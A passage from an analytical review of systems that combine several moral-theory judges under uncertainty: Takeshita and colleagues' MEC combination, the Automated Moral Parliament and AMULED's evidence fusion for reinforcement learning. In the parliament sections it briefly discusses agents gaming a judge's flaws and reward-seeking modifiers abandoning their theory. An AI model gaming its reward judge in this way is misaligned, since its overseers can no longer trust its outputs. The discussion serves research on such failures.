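The virtue judge's scores took more steps to produce. Takeshita and colleagues listed the trait words in its training data and looked them up in SenticNet, a database that records how positive or negative words are, which left 695 words. For each act, the judge estimates how likely the person is to show each trait, and the sentiment of the most probable word becomes the score. Ruth's false promise gets a negative score if the top word is "dishonest" and a positive one if it is "compassionate". Since only one word counts, the method can't represent an act as both kind and dishonest, which is how a virtue ethicist would describe Ruth's promise. Sentiment is also a poor guide to virtue. The ETHICS traits include "shy" and "awkward", which have negative connotations, but shy people aren't acting wrongly.

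### Why a probability is not a degree of choiceworthiness

The deontological judge's probability measures its confidence that a label applies, not how wrong the act is. Suppose one person takes a colleague's yoghurt from the office fridge, and a doctor breaks a patient's confidence to warn the patient's wife about an infection. The judge might assign a 98% probability that taking the yoghurt is impermissible and only 60% that the doctor's disclosure is. If these probabilities were used as measures of choiceworthiness, taking the yoghurt would count as much worse than the disclosure. Yet if the doctor did act wrongly, betraying a patient is surely more serious than stealing a yoghurt.

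Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that "probability is not a choiceworthiness itself", so when a theory only ranks acts, as they say deontology typically does, they keep only the order of the outputs. This removes the misleading distances between the probabilities, but the yoghurt still ranks below the breach of confidence because the order is also misleading.

The paper also describes using a cutoff. With a 50% cutoff, an act with an 80% probability of being wrong and one with a 60% probability both count as wrong. This is closer to what the label means, but the judge's output no longer shows which of two wrong acts is worse.

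The utilitarian score has a similar weakness because it comes from a model trained only on rankings, but Takeshita and colleagues treat it as a cardinal quantity.

### The four steps of MEC

The credence-weighted sum in MEC makes sense only if the theories use the same scale. Takeshita and colleagues, drawing on MacAskill and colleagues, implemented a version that adds three steps for theories that use different scales.

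Suppose that in Ruth's case the family facing eviction has a dog, which would suffer a loss of 12 units. Ruth has 30% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only people, 10% in one that also counts animals, 30% in Kantian deontology and 30% in virtue ethics.

The procedure begins by merging theories that share a scale. The two utilitarian theories do, because they agree about the value of everything that happens to people. The merged score of an option is the average of the theories' scores, weighted by credence:

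merged score = Σ (credence × score) / Σ credence

The theory that counts only people assigns 87 units to the lie and 29 to the open request, while the one that also counts the dog assigns them 99 and 33. The merged theory has a credence of 40%, and its score for the lie is (0.3 × 87 + 0.1 × 99) / 0.4 = 90. The request gets 30 and staying out of it gets 0.

Next, theories that only rank the options receive Borda scores, named after a voting rule:

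Borda score = number of options ranked below this one − number ranked above it

The Kantian permits both asking and staying out, so these tie for first place. Each scores 1 because it has one option below it and none above. The lie scores −2 because it has two options above it and none below. Suppose the virtue ethicist ranks asking first and ties the other two options for second. Asking then scores 2, and the others score −1 each.

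The third step divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. This is about 37.4 for the merged utilitarian theory and 1.41 for each of the others. Finally, the procedure multiplies each result by the theory's credence and adds across theories:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence × score / standard deviation)

| Option | Utilitarian (40%) | Kantian (30%) | Virtue ethics (30%) | Weighted sum |
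|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise falsely | 90 → 2.41 | −2 → −1.41 | −1 → −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Ask for a gift | 30 → 0.80 | 1 → 0.71 | 2 → 1.41 | 0.96 |
| Stay out of it | 0 → 0.00 | 1 → 0.71 | −1 → −0.71 | 0.00 |

Ruth should ask openly. If she split the rest of her credence equally between the other two theories, she would need more than about 57% credence in utilitarianism for the procedure to recommend the lie.

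### What the division does

Without the third step, the lie would score higher, 35.1 to 12.9, only because the utilitarian numbers happen to be larger. Even 5% credence in utilitarianism would decide the result.

Szabo and colleagues give an example in which deontology has the larger numbers. Their firefighting robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% in a deontological theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism favors the left. They prove that under this form of MEC a theory can dominate however low the credence in it, provided its stakes are high enough. They don't accept normalization as a solution, because they regard the high stakes as part of the theory. They would rather leave out the most extreme scores before averaging, or use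 the median.

MacAskill and colleagues defend dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation when the theories have no common scale. A theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from doing that. Making it equal for all theories therefore gives theories held with equal credence equal influence. An earlier proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, which they discuss for comparison, equalizes the gap between the best and worst scores instead. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which every lie is as bad as anything can be. Lockhart's rule, if applied across all possible choices, forbids her to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. The absolutist theory has this much influence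 because it scores nearly every act at one extreme or the other. That also gives it a large standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces its influence.

Researchers must also decide which acts to include when calculating the standard deviation. Ideally, these would be a representative sample of all acts, so that a theory could treat the present choice as more or less important than usual. Takeshita and colleagues thought such a sample too hard to select and used only the options under consideration. MacAskill and colleagues also tentatively prefer using only those options, partly because nobody could calculate a score across all conceivable options.

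The drawback is greatest when there are only two options. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the gap between them 2 for every theory that prefers one to the other, however large or small the original gap was. MEC becomes a vote weighted by credence, or a simple majority vote if the credences are equal and no theory is indifferent. Stakes have no effect, although they are the usual reason for preferring MEC to My Favourite Option.

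The result also depends on how someone lists the options. If Ruth has 58% credence in utilitarianism and 21% in each of the other theories, the lie narrowly wins. If someone lists staying out of it twice, in different words, asking wins instead. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this problem for both Borda scores and standard deviations, and solve it by giving each option a size, so that two halves of one option count no more than the whole. Takeshita and colleagues' formulas just count options, which would be risky in a system that receives its options as free text and might not recognize a paraphrase.

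Merging theories that share a scale before dividing by the standard deviation causes a stranger problem, which MacAskill and colleagues identified in a similar procedure. In their example, a theory with credence 4/9 ranks three options A, B, C. A second theory, with credence 2/9, scores them 20, 10 and 0, and a third, with credence 3/9 and the same scale as the second, scores them 0, 10 and 20. Merging the second and third theories nearly cancels out their preferences, leaving scores of 8, 10 and 12. Dividing by the small standard deviation then gives this slight preference for C as much weight as a strong one, and C wins. But if the decision-maker stops believing the second theory and redistributes its credence to the other two in proportion to theirs, A wins, even though losing the support of a theory that favors A should not help A. This didn't affect Takeshita and colleagues' experiments,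 since no two of their judges shared a scale, but it would matter to anyone who added a second utilitarian judge.

The paper that combines three fine-tuned models gives its three theories equal credence, citing a 2020 survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. *Accounting for Context* (2026) drops the assumption that credences are fixed. In its version of the firefighting example, utilitarianism has a credence of 0.2 when the robot assesses the left room and 0.6 when it assesses the right, and deontology has the remaining 0.8 and 0.4. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The weighted sums are therefore 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room.

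### Results

Takeshita and colleagues first tested the system on the short items from the commonsense part of ETHICS, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Commonsense items judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined by MEC | 82.3% |

None of the judges had been fine-tuned on commonsense items. But the utilitarian judge's pleasantness score has no natural point at which acts become wrong, so Takeshita and colleagues used 1,000 commonsense training items to choose one.

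They then asked three Japanese doctoral students in philosophy to assess the outputs on 20 pairs of acts from the same test set. The students couldn't evaluate four of the pairs, which lacked context. On the remaining 16, the combined system matched their moral judgement 14 times and Delphi 13 times. With so few pairs, the combined system's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%, so the comparison can't show which system is better.

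The students also rated whether each judge's output suited its theory. On the items that all three answered, they approved 12 of 12 utilitarian outputs, 13 of 15 deontological outputs and 17 of 17 virtue ethics outputs. This is the study's only direct check of whether the judges follow their theories. But the acts came from a dataset of clear-cut cases, so a judge with no information about utilitarianism could also have scored 12 out of 12.

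The students were less impressed with the system as an adviser. Two of the three preferred Delphi's answers to one question at a time over a ranking of options, because they thought people want to know whether an act is acceptable and a ranking is little use when the options tie. The third thought people would find a ranking easier to accept than a single answer they hadn't expected. When asked which system would help someone without training in ethics, one student chose the combined system, because consulting several positions seemed more plausible, and the other two chose neither. All three thought neither would help an expert.

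Their main complaint was that neither system gives reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had hoped that the three separate verdicts would serve as a kind of explanation, but accepted that they did not. They suggest adding a template for each theory, so that the utilitarian judge's ranking, for example, would always come with the statement that the preferred act has the higher utility. This would make matters worse if the judge isn't faithful, because the user would see the same utilitarian reason whether the judge had compared utilities or merely detected that B was frowned upon, and could not tell which.

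### Agreement with common sense as a measure of success

Choosing between judges by their scores on the commonsense test can favor a judge that ignores the theory it is supposed to apply. Takeshita and colleagues used moral theories so that a machine could disagree with common sense when common sense is mistaken, but the test counts every such disagreement as an error. If utilitarianism departs from common sense on 15 acts out of 100, a perfectly faithful utilitarian judge would score 85%, while a judge that ignored utilitarianism and reported what most people think would score 100%.

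Takeshita and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that a theory-based judge should not agree perfectly with common sense, but that people won't use one that disagrees with it too much. This is a reasonable point about what users will accept, but it doesn't help us tell whether a particular disagreement comes from the theory or from a mistake. They also leave open how much agreement is desirable.

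Principled disagreement probably explains few of the errors in this experiment. The items are clear-cut, so faithful judges of all three kinds should agree with common sense on nearly every one. The deontological judge's score of 71.5% is therefore unlikely to reflect Kantian principles. It scored an estimated 94% on single items in its own format, which suggests that much of the problem came from the conversion, which used "I am a human" and put acts in place of duties. A better conversion might raise the score without making the judgments more deontological.

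The rise to 82.3% from combining the judges needs the same caution. It may not be a benefit of consulting several theories, because combining any three imperfect judges can raise accuracy, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges with these accuracies made their errors independently and decided by majority vote. The chance that all three are right is 0.765 × 0.715 × 0.771, or about 0.422. The chance that exactly two are right is 0.125 + 0.168 + 0.130, or about 0.423. The vote would therefore be right about 84.5% of the time. If the judges' mistakes overlapped as much as possible, it would be right only 76.5% of the time, the accuracy of the middle judge.

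The actual result is much closer to the figure for independent errors, but the comparison is rough, so it may not count against the single-moral-sense hypothesis. MEC can combine graded scores, so when it standardizes them over more than two acts, one judge with an extreme score may outweigh two with mild ones, which can't happen in a simple vote. Takeshita and colleagues also don't report which acts they used to standardize the scores of single items, or where they set the cutoff between right and wrong for the combined score. Either choice could move the result by a few points.

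More importantly, independent errors needn't come from independent moral views. Three imprecise thermometers in the same room will give slightly different readings, but their average will usually be more accurate than any one of them because they all measure the same temperature. Similarly, the three judges may all have learned the same general sense of acceptability. Their errors would still differ, because one judge's inputs present an act as an experience to be ranked by pleasantness, another's as a duty of human beings and the third's as a display of one of 695 traits. But combining judges that were faithful to their theories would also improve accuracy on this test, since it consists of cases on which they should agree, so the improvement is compatible with either explanation.

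To separate the contribution of the theories from the effect of averaging, Takeshita and colleagues could have trained three models on ordinary moral judgements, given each a different input format, and combined them in the same way. If that system had improved as much, the theories would have added nothing to the gain. The team could also have compared MEC with a majority vote of their own three judges to see whether the Borda scores and standard deviations made any difference.

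If the goal were agreement with common sense, simpler methods would work. Takeshita and Rzepka later found that GPT-4o, given eight examples and no moral theory, correctly judged 94.3% of the commonsense items in their Japanese dataset. The items and the language differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 82.3%, but it suggests that a general model can predict what most people think without using three theories.

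Takeshita and colleagues say they didn't test their system on moral dilemmas. The experiment therefore had no cases where the theories diverge, and such cases are needed to test both the judges and the method of combining them. When three faithful judges agree about an act, My Favourite Theory, a majority vote and MEC all give the same answer, whatever the credences. Any disagreement between the judges in this experiment was probably due to a mistake by one of them.

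They argue for using theories partly because a theory-based judge, unlike Delphi, can be right or wrong relative to its theory, even on questions that divide the public. This holds only if the version of the theory is stated, but a researcher who stated one for each theory could run a better test by giving all three judges cases like Ruth's and marking each judge against its own theory. The utilitarian judge would earn credit for recommending the lie, and the deontological judge for condemning it. The JETHICS dataset, which Takeshita and Rzepka published two years later, doesn't allow this test because it again gives each theory separate items.

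## The Automated Moral Parliament and its scoring experiment

MEC adds up the theories' scores for options that somebody else has supplied. Delegates in a moral parliament can also propose new options, such as letting Ruth work off the loan. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that an AI system could run such a parliament internally and consult it before acting.

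### Reasons for automating the parliament

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought a system guided by a parliament would be less likely to overlook something morally important than one guided by a single theory. They also expected a parliament to be harder to game. A system trained to please a judge tends to find the judge's mistakes, but an answer that exploits a flaw in one judge would still have to get past the others. They added that an unsure delegate could ask people for help, and that a parliament might restrain a misbehaving system faster than people could.

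Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives an example of the bargaining in a parliament of 40% utilitarian delegates, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists. The utilitarians want to replace humanity with beings that produce well-being more efficiently. The Kantians firmly oppose this but don't mind how well people live, so the two groups agree to preserve humanity and maximize its well-being. This indifference is odd for Kantians, since Kant held that we have a duty to help others. Hendrycks thinks a parliament would make catastrophe less likely but doesn't claim that it guarantees a good outcome. The philosophers Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also argue for a parliamentary approach to giving AI systems appropriate values and suggest ways to test it.

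Both the bargaining and the resistance to gaming depend on the delegates being different. The utilitarian and Kantian delegates can trade only because they have different priorities. If a misleading answer has a one in ten chance of fooling each of three delegates, it fools all three one time in 1,000 when their flaws are unrelated, but one time in ten when they share the same flaw.

### How the delegates write and score answers

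In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) turned the proposal into a design for a system that answers moral questions. Each delegate represents one theory and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator acts as the theory's judge, scoring from 0 to 1 how well any answer fits the theory.

All the generators answer the question simultaneously. The answers then move around a circle. Each modifier rewrites its neighbour's answer and passes it on, until every delegate has worked on every answer, which takes two rounds with three delegates. The evaluators then score the three finished answers, and the system returns the one with the highest credence-weighted total, as in MEC.

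Ouwerx and colleagues want the delegates to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but their procedure picks the highest total, so any compromise has to come from the rewriting. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 prevents a theory from dominating through enormous numbers, as deontology did in the firefighting example. But a theory whose scores vary more still has more influence, because the design doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation.

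The generators and modifiers learn by trial and error. A generator is rewarded when its own evaluator gives its answer a high score. A modifier is rewarded for scoring well with its own evaluator, for raising the total score, and for producing the round's highest-scoring answer. Ouwerx and colleagues worried that these rewards would create a "people pleaser" that abandons its theory to win, so they withhold most of the bonus for winning unless the modifier's own evaluator scores the answer above a set threshold.

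Some scores from the paper's appendix show why the threshold is needed. The answer that we should sacrifice one life to save many gets 0.1 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics, for a total of 0.63 with equal credences. The answer that we may not sacrifice one life to save five gets 1, 0 and 0.6, for a total of 0.53. A deontological modifier could win by recommending the sacrifice, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would get almost no bonus. It would still earn credit for the higher total, so the threshold only weakens this incentive.

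The threshold also depends on the evaluator detecting when a modifier's answers no longer follow its theory. If the deontological evaluator has learned only a general sense of what people find acceptable, a modifier can give answers that aren't deontological and keep its bonus, as long as they sound acceptable.

### Sharing food on a desert island

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with the example of twenty people stranded on an island with limited food. The table shows each delegate's answer in both rounds.

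| Original author | First answer | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | Equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food | Utilitarian: shares in proportion to the calories people say they need | Virtue ethicist: the same, but nobody may lie about their needs |
| Utilitarian | Shares according to people's value to the group, to help it survive | Virtue ethicist: what people need to be productive, but they should donate any extra | Deontologist: the same, but donating the extra is a moral obligation |
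| Virtue ethicist | Food for those in need, because it is virtuous to protect the weak | Deontologist: food for everyone, with priority for those in need | Utilitarian: the same, with the remainder as a reward for productive work |

The first rewrite drops the deontologist's equal shares. A deontologist might accept this if the right were to have one's needs met, but the original answer was that everyone should get the same amount. The utilitarian's stated reason is that "basic needs must be upheld", which sounds more like a right than a claim about well-being. A better utilitarian reason would have been that food does more good for a starving person than for someone who has nearly had enough. The virtue ethicist then adds a ban on lying, which the deontologist would have wanted anyway.

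The deontologist's rewrite of the utilitarian answer is the least faithful of the six. It describes donating as an obligation but leaves the distribution unchanged. Under this answer, a survivor who can't work because of a broken leg is entitled only to what others are obliged to give away. The delegate began by asserting everyone's equal right to food, so it should have objected. Instead it changed only the vocabulary, as the single-moral-sense hypothesis would predict.

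The virtue ethicist's answer is preserved best. Both rewrites change who gets food, for reasons that suit the delegate making the change, and people in need still come first. The utilitarian may have gained little, however, because if food is very short, none will be left for rewards.

Ouwerx and colleagues didn't train any modifiers, so the example doesn't show how models would behave. Later evidence suggests that discussion can change verdicts even when the participants don't represent different theories. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models approved of violating moral norms more than the same model did alone.

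### Contradictory amendments and circular preferences

Ouwerx and colleagues worried that modifiers would contradict their own theories. If modifiers could only add text, a deontological modifier given an answer that recommends killing one person to save five couldn't remove that recommendation. It might endorse the killing as compassionate to get high scores from the other two evaluators. Or it might add that the previous answer is immoral and propose its own, which follows the rule against deleting text but isn't a compromise. Letting modifiers change anything avoids these problems, but they may then delete the whole answer and start again. Ouwerx and colleagues still recommend unrestricted editing and expect to deal with such behavior case by case.

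They also repeat Newberry and Ord's warning that a parliament's choices can form a cycle. Deciding many questions together reduces the problem, but the combined decision may be too large to debate. The scoring rule shouldn't cause cycles by itself if each evaluator gives an answer the same score whatever the alternatives are, because each answer then has one fixed total, and fixed totals can't form a cycle. The rewriting could still cause cycles, because the answers that reach the evaluators depend on the answers the delegates started with.

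### What the experiment tested

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They used the 2023 versions of three chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each chatbot received 40 questions with answers, along with three scores that people had picked for each answer, one per theory. It then scored 20 new answers under all three theories. Ouwerx and colleagues decided against taking the examples from ETHICS because its labels are binary and the evaluators need scores between 0 and 1.

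They measured the error by adding up the squared differences over all 60 scores:

loss = Σ (chatbot's score − human-picked score)²

A loss of 3 means the chatbot typically missed by about 0.22. For comparison, the same chatbots also scored the 20 answers without seeing any examples. The paper describes these baselines as giving a single score for all three theories, but its appendix lists three scores for each answer. The last column of the table gives the losses calculated from those three scores.

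| Chatbot (2023) | Loss with 40 examples | Reported baseline loss | Baseline loss from the printed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.98 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| Bard | 3.39 | 12.23 | 12.18 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 10.6 | 5.28 |

The reported loss fell by 57.3% on average. Ouwerx and colleagues call this strong evidence that evaluators with several theories are closer to human ethics than evaluators with a single score. But only one side of the comparison had examples. These would help a chatbot however many theories it used, because they show how people used the scale and that the task is to score the answer given.

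Without examples, Bard seems to have missed that last point. One question is whether it is permissible to harvest organs from prisoners, and the answer is no. Bard gave this answer 0.1 for deontology, apparently because it scored the harvesting instead of the answer. Ten of the 20 test answers begin with "No". If we subtract each of Bard's scores on those ten answers from 1, its baseline loss falls from 12.18 to 4.26. About nine tenths of Bard's improvement may therefore come from scoring the answer instead of the action.

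A baseline with only one score per answer would also be at a disadvantage, because one number can't match three different targets. For example, the human-picked scores for refusing to harvest the organs are 0.9 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.7 for virtue ethics. The best single score is their average, 0.53, which still adds 0.45 to the loss. Across all 20 items, the best possible single scores would give a total loss of 2.77, but that is lower than any chatbot's loss with three scores and 40 examples.

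If the baselines gave three scores, as described in the appendix, they didn't have this handicap. In that case, both versions judged by all three theories, and the experiment measured only the effect of the examples. ChatGPT's loss would have fallen by 28%, not the reported 64%.

### How much the evaluators learned

Giving every answer 0.8 under every theory would produce a loss of 3.66, slightly lower than ChatGPT's loss with examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbots, since 0.8 is roughly the average of the test scores, which they had no access to. Claude's loss was clearly lower than 3.66, so its scores reflected some differences between individual items.

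When the chatbots were given examples, nearly two thirds of their error came from the utilitarian scores. A rule based only on the first word of the answer would have done at least as well as any of them. In the 40 examples, answers that begin with "No" have an average utilitarian score of 0.35, and the others average 0.72. Using those two numbers for the test answers would have given a utilitarian error of 1.82, compared with 1.90 for Claude, 2.25 for Bard and 2.39 for ChatGPT. Claude's scores for the two groups averaged 0.34 and 0.73.

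The chatbots may have relied on the stock association that utilitarians dislike rules, rather than on an answer's first word, since many of the "No" answers defend a moral rule, such as keeping promises. That association is misleading when following the rule also does the most good. For example, one test answer says that it is wrong to make money by preying on vulnerable people. Its human-picked utilitarian score is 0.8, presumably because such exploitation does a lot of harm, but Claude and ChatGPT gave it 0.2 and Bard gave it 0.3.

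### The human-picked scores

Some of the scores people picked are doubtful too. The answer that the state should not execute even the worst criminals gets 1 for deontology and 0.1 for utilitarianism. Yet Kant argued that murderers must die, and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, opposed the death penalty. Modern Kantians can reject execution, and utilitarians can support it if they think it deters murder, but scores this extreme make sense only if the version of each theory is specified.

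The answer that humans may ethically eat meat gets 0.7 for utilitarianism. A utilitarian who counts animal suffering would probably score it much lower, unless the animals had lived well. But the answer that sentient animals deserve protection from cruelty and harm also gets 0.7, so it isn't clear whether the utilitarian scores give animal suffering full weight.

The answer in favour of sacrificing one life scores 0.8 on virtue and the answer against scores 0.6, but these scores are hard to interpret. A virtue ethicist might see compassion in the first answer and respect for life in the second. The scores would then measure how virtuous each answer sounds, which doesn't settle what to do. Swapping them would still change the parliament's decision, with the answer against the sacrifice winning by 0.60 to 0.57.

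On the 20 test answers, the deontology and virtue ethics scores differ by only 0.175 on average, and by no more than 0.1 on 11 of them, while the deontology and utilitarian scores differ by 0.375 on average. This doesn't mean that the scorers treated deontology and virtue ethics as one theory, because most of the answers are respectable and score highly on both, with averages of 0.82 for deontology and 0.895 for virtue ethics. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, is only 0.25. For deontology and utilitarianism it is −0.45, so the scorers tended to rate an answer lower on one of those theories when they rated it higher on the other.

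The scores are also inconsistent in places. Two of the 40 examples contain almost the same question, whether one may break a promise when something more important comes up, and in both the answer is that promises should always be kept. One gets 0.8 for virtue ethics and the other 0.6. That difference is larger than the average gap between the deontology and virtue scores, so a low loss on this test would be weak evidence that an evaluator can tell the two theories apart.

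## Five prompted theories as a reward signal for a learning agent

Ouwerx and colleagues planned to train models on their evaluators' scores but only tested the evaluators. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used a separate judge for each theory in training. They called their system AMULED, and the journal version, *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026), gives fuller results.

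AMULED trains an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action, and it gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to favor actions that bring higher rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman (*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, 2020) had already trained agents whose credence was split across several ethical theories, and found that this can curb the extreme behavior that comes from following just one. For AMULED, Dubey and colleagues added a language model that judges what each theory recommends, so nobody has to write the ethical rewards by hand.

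### What the judges read

The judges are five prompted copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model from OpenAI. Each represents a family of related theories, which Dubey and colleagues call a moral cluster. Three are the families discussed so far. The other two are care ethics, which starts from relationships and the needs of particular people, and social justice ethics, which starts from fair institutions.

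| Cluster | Theories listed in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Classical, preference and rule utilitarianism; ethical egoism; prioritarianism |
| Deontological | Kantian ethics; prima facie duties; rights-based ethics; divine command theory |
| Virtue | Aristotelian, neo-Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics |
| Care | Nel Noddings's care ethics; moral particularism; Ubuntu; feminist ethics |
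| Social justice | John Rawls's theory of justice; contractarianism; the capabilities approach; environmental ethics |

Every judge reads the descriptions of all five clusters. A second part of the prompt describes the agent's situation, lists the available actions and gives a credence for each cluster. The virtue judge's prompt gives virtue ethics a credence of 1.0 and the others 0.0. The judges' instructions differ only in which cluster gets the 1.0. The model explains its reasoning and then gives each action a "probability of belief", and these probabilities must add up to 1.

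The clusters mix theories that disagree. The prompt defines consequentialists as maximizing overall good, but it also lists ethical egoism, which holds that people should pursue their own interests. In Ruth's case, a classical utilitarian would recommend the false promise. A rule utilitarian would probably tell her to ask openly, and an egoist might tell her to stay out of it, since she has nothing to gain. The consequentialist judge could recommend any of the three and still match part of its description. The care cluster includes moral particularism, which the prompt labels "anti-theory" because it denies that general principles settle particular cases.

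The prompt also specifies which facts the judges should consider. In one of the two tasks, a robot crosses a room full of babies to fetch milk, and every judge must focus on "the immediate impact of each move", including whether it wakes a sleeping baby or comforts a crying one. A consequentialist would consider these effects anyway, but a Kantian would want to know the robot's maxim, which the prompt doesn't supply.

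### Combining the five answers

Dubey and colleagues combine the judges' verdicts as if they were sensor readings. They took their method from the computer scientist Fuyuan Xiao, who designs ways to combine readings from several instruments. In *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure*, Xiao (2018) used a closely related version to diagnose a fault in a motor using readings from three vibration sensors.

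The method rests on Dempster's rule, a formula for combining two independent pieces of evidence. When each piece gives probabilities to single actions, the rule multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to 1:

combined(*a*) = *m*₁(*a*) × *m*₂(*a*) / Σ *m*₁(*b*) × *m*₂(*b*)

Here *m*₁(*a*) is the first judge's belief in action *a*, and the sum runs over every action *b*. The rule can give very bad results when judges conflict. Suppose one judge gives 0.99 to going up and 0.01 to going right, and another gives 0.99 to going left and 0.01 to going right. Up and left each get zero from one of the judges, so their products are zero. Going right therefore ends up with a belief of 1, although both judges gave it only 0.01.

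Xiao's remedy adjusts the evidence before applying the rule. AMULED does this in several steps. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and four judges give A 0.7 and B 0.3, while the fifth gives A 0.1 and B 0.9.

First, the method measures how far apart each pair of judges is, using the belief Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ) = *H*((*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ)/2) − ½*H*(*m*ᵢ) − ½*H*(*m*ⱼ)

*H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a judge spreads its belief: *H*(*m*) = −Σ *m*(*a*) log *m*(*a*). The divergence is 0 when two judges agree exactly, and 0.205 between the dissenter and any other judge, using natural logarithms.

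Next, the method averages each judge's divergence from the other four. For the dissenter the average is 0.205. Each member of the majority differs from only one judge in four, so its average is 0.051. A judge's credibility is the inverse of this average, rescaled so that the five credibilities add up to 1:

credibilityᵢ = (1/*D̄*ᵢ) / Σ (1/*D̄*ₛ)

Each judge in the majority gets a credibility of 4/17, and the dissenter gets 1/17. The method then multiplies each credibility by the judge's information volume (Xiao's term), which here is *e* raised to the power of that judge's entropy, and rescales again to get the final weights.

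| | Each of the four | The dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average divergence from the others | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| Credibility | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| Information volume | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Final weight | 23.9% | 4.5% |

The dissenter's share of the influence has fallen from a fifth to less than a twentieth. With base-2 logarithms, its weight would be 4.0%.

The weighted average belief in A is 0.955 × 0.7 + 0.045 × 0.1, or about 0.673. The method then uses Dempster's rule to combine five copies of this average, one for each judge, adding them one at a time. Belief in A rises from 0.673 to 0.81, 0.90, 0.95 and finally 0.97. The combined beliefs are rescaled to add up to 1 across the actions and used as rewards, so the agent would get 0.97 for choosing A and 0.03 for choosing B.

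The plain average of the five judges is 0.58. Reducing the dissenter's weight raises it to 0.67, and the repeated combination accounts for the rest of the increase. Combining five copies of the plain average, without any reweighting, would still give 0.83.

### What this assumes about dissent and independence

When several sensors monitor a machine, it makes sense to distrust the one that disagrees with the rest. Wang and Xiao (2019), in *An Improved Multi-Source Data Fusion Method Based on the Belief Entropy*, describe a car that has lost power, with five sensors and three possible faults. One sensor had broken because the engine exceeded its speed limit, and it disagreed with the other four. Their variant of the fusion method cut its weight to 7%. This is reasonable because the car has a real fault, and four working sensors will tend to point towards it.

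A theory that disagrees with four others isn't necessarily wrong. If four judges approve of Ruth's lie because it saves a family's home, and the deontologist objects that it deceives the lender, the method treats the deontologist like a damaged sensor. But the deontologist may have noticed something the other judges missed, which is a main reason to consult several theories. Dubey and colleagues compare ethical disagreement to sensor noise and describe the reduced weight of conflicting judges as an advantage.

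The weights also depend on how one counts theories. Suppose there were only two judges, one giving A 0.7 and the other 0.1. They would have equal credibility, and the second would have a final weight of about 43%. Listing the first judge's theory four times, under slightly different names, would reduce that to 4.5%. My Favourite Theory has a similar weakness, but dividing a theory into variants makes it weaker there instead of stronger.

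The formulas don't include credences, which appear only in the prompt, where they tell the model which judge to be. Dubey and colleagues weight the clusters equally and say that users could choose other weights. Xiao's related version includes such weights, but they represent a sensor's reliability. Engineers usually assess reliability by comparing a sensor's readings with the true values over a long period, and nobody has a record of true moral values to compare the judges with.

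Information volume is also an odd measure because it gives more weight to judges who spread their belief evenly. With two actions, a judge who can't decide between them gets twice the information volume of one who is certain. This puts a theory with firm prohibitions at a disadvantage. If the only options were lying and asking, a Kantian judge who was sure that Ruth mustn't lie would have less influence than a judge who was undecided.

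Xiao's setting allows a better way to express indecision, because Dempster–Shafer theory, the framework that Dempster's rule belongs to, can assign belief to a set of possibilities. For one sensor on Xiao's motor, at one vibration frequency, about 75% of the belief went to "one of these three faults", meaning that the sensor's readings could hardly distinguish them. Such sets would suit deontology, which often permits several actions without preferring any. Dubey and colleagues ask for a probability for each single action, so a Kantian judge that finds two actions equally permissible has to give the same answer, 0.5 and 0.5, as a judge that has no idea.

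The repeated combination also relies on independence, since agreement justifies extra confidence only if the judges reached their views separately. AMULED's judges are one model reading nearly the same prompt, and the final step goes further by combining an average with copies of itself. Five judges who each give A 0.7 would end up with a combined belief of 0.99, even if they were one judge with five names. (If they agreed exactly, the credibility formula would divide by zero, so the program would need a special rule.)

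### Training the agent

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns its main task, such as reaching the milk quickly, without any ethical reward. Dubey and colleagues call the result the base policy. In the second stage, they copy this policy and continue training with a new reward:

reward = combined belief in the chosen action − λ × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy:

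KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(*a*) × log(new(*a*) / base(*a*))

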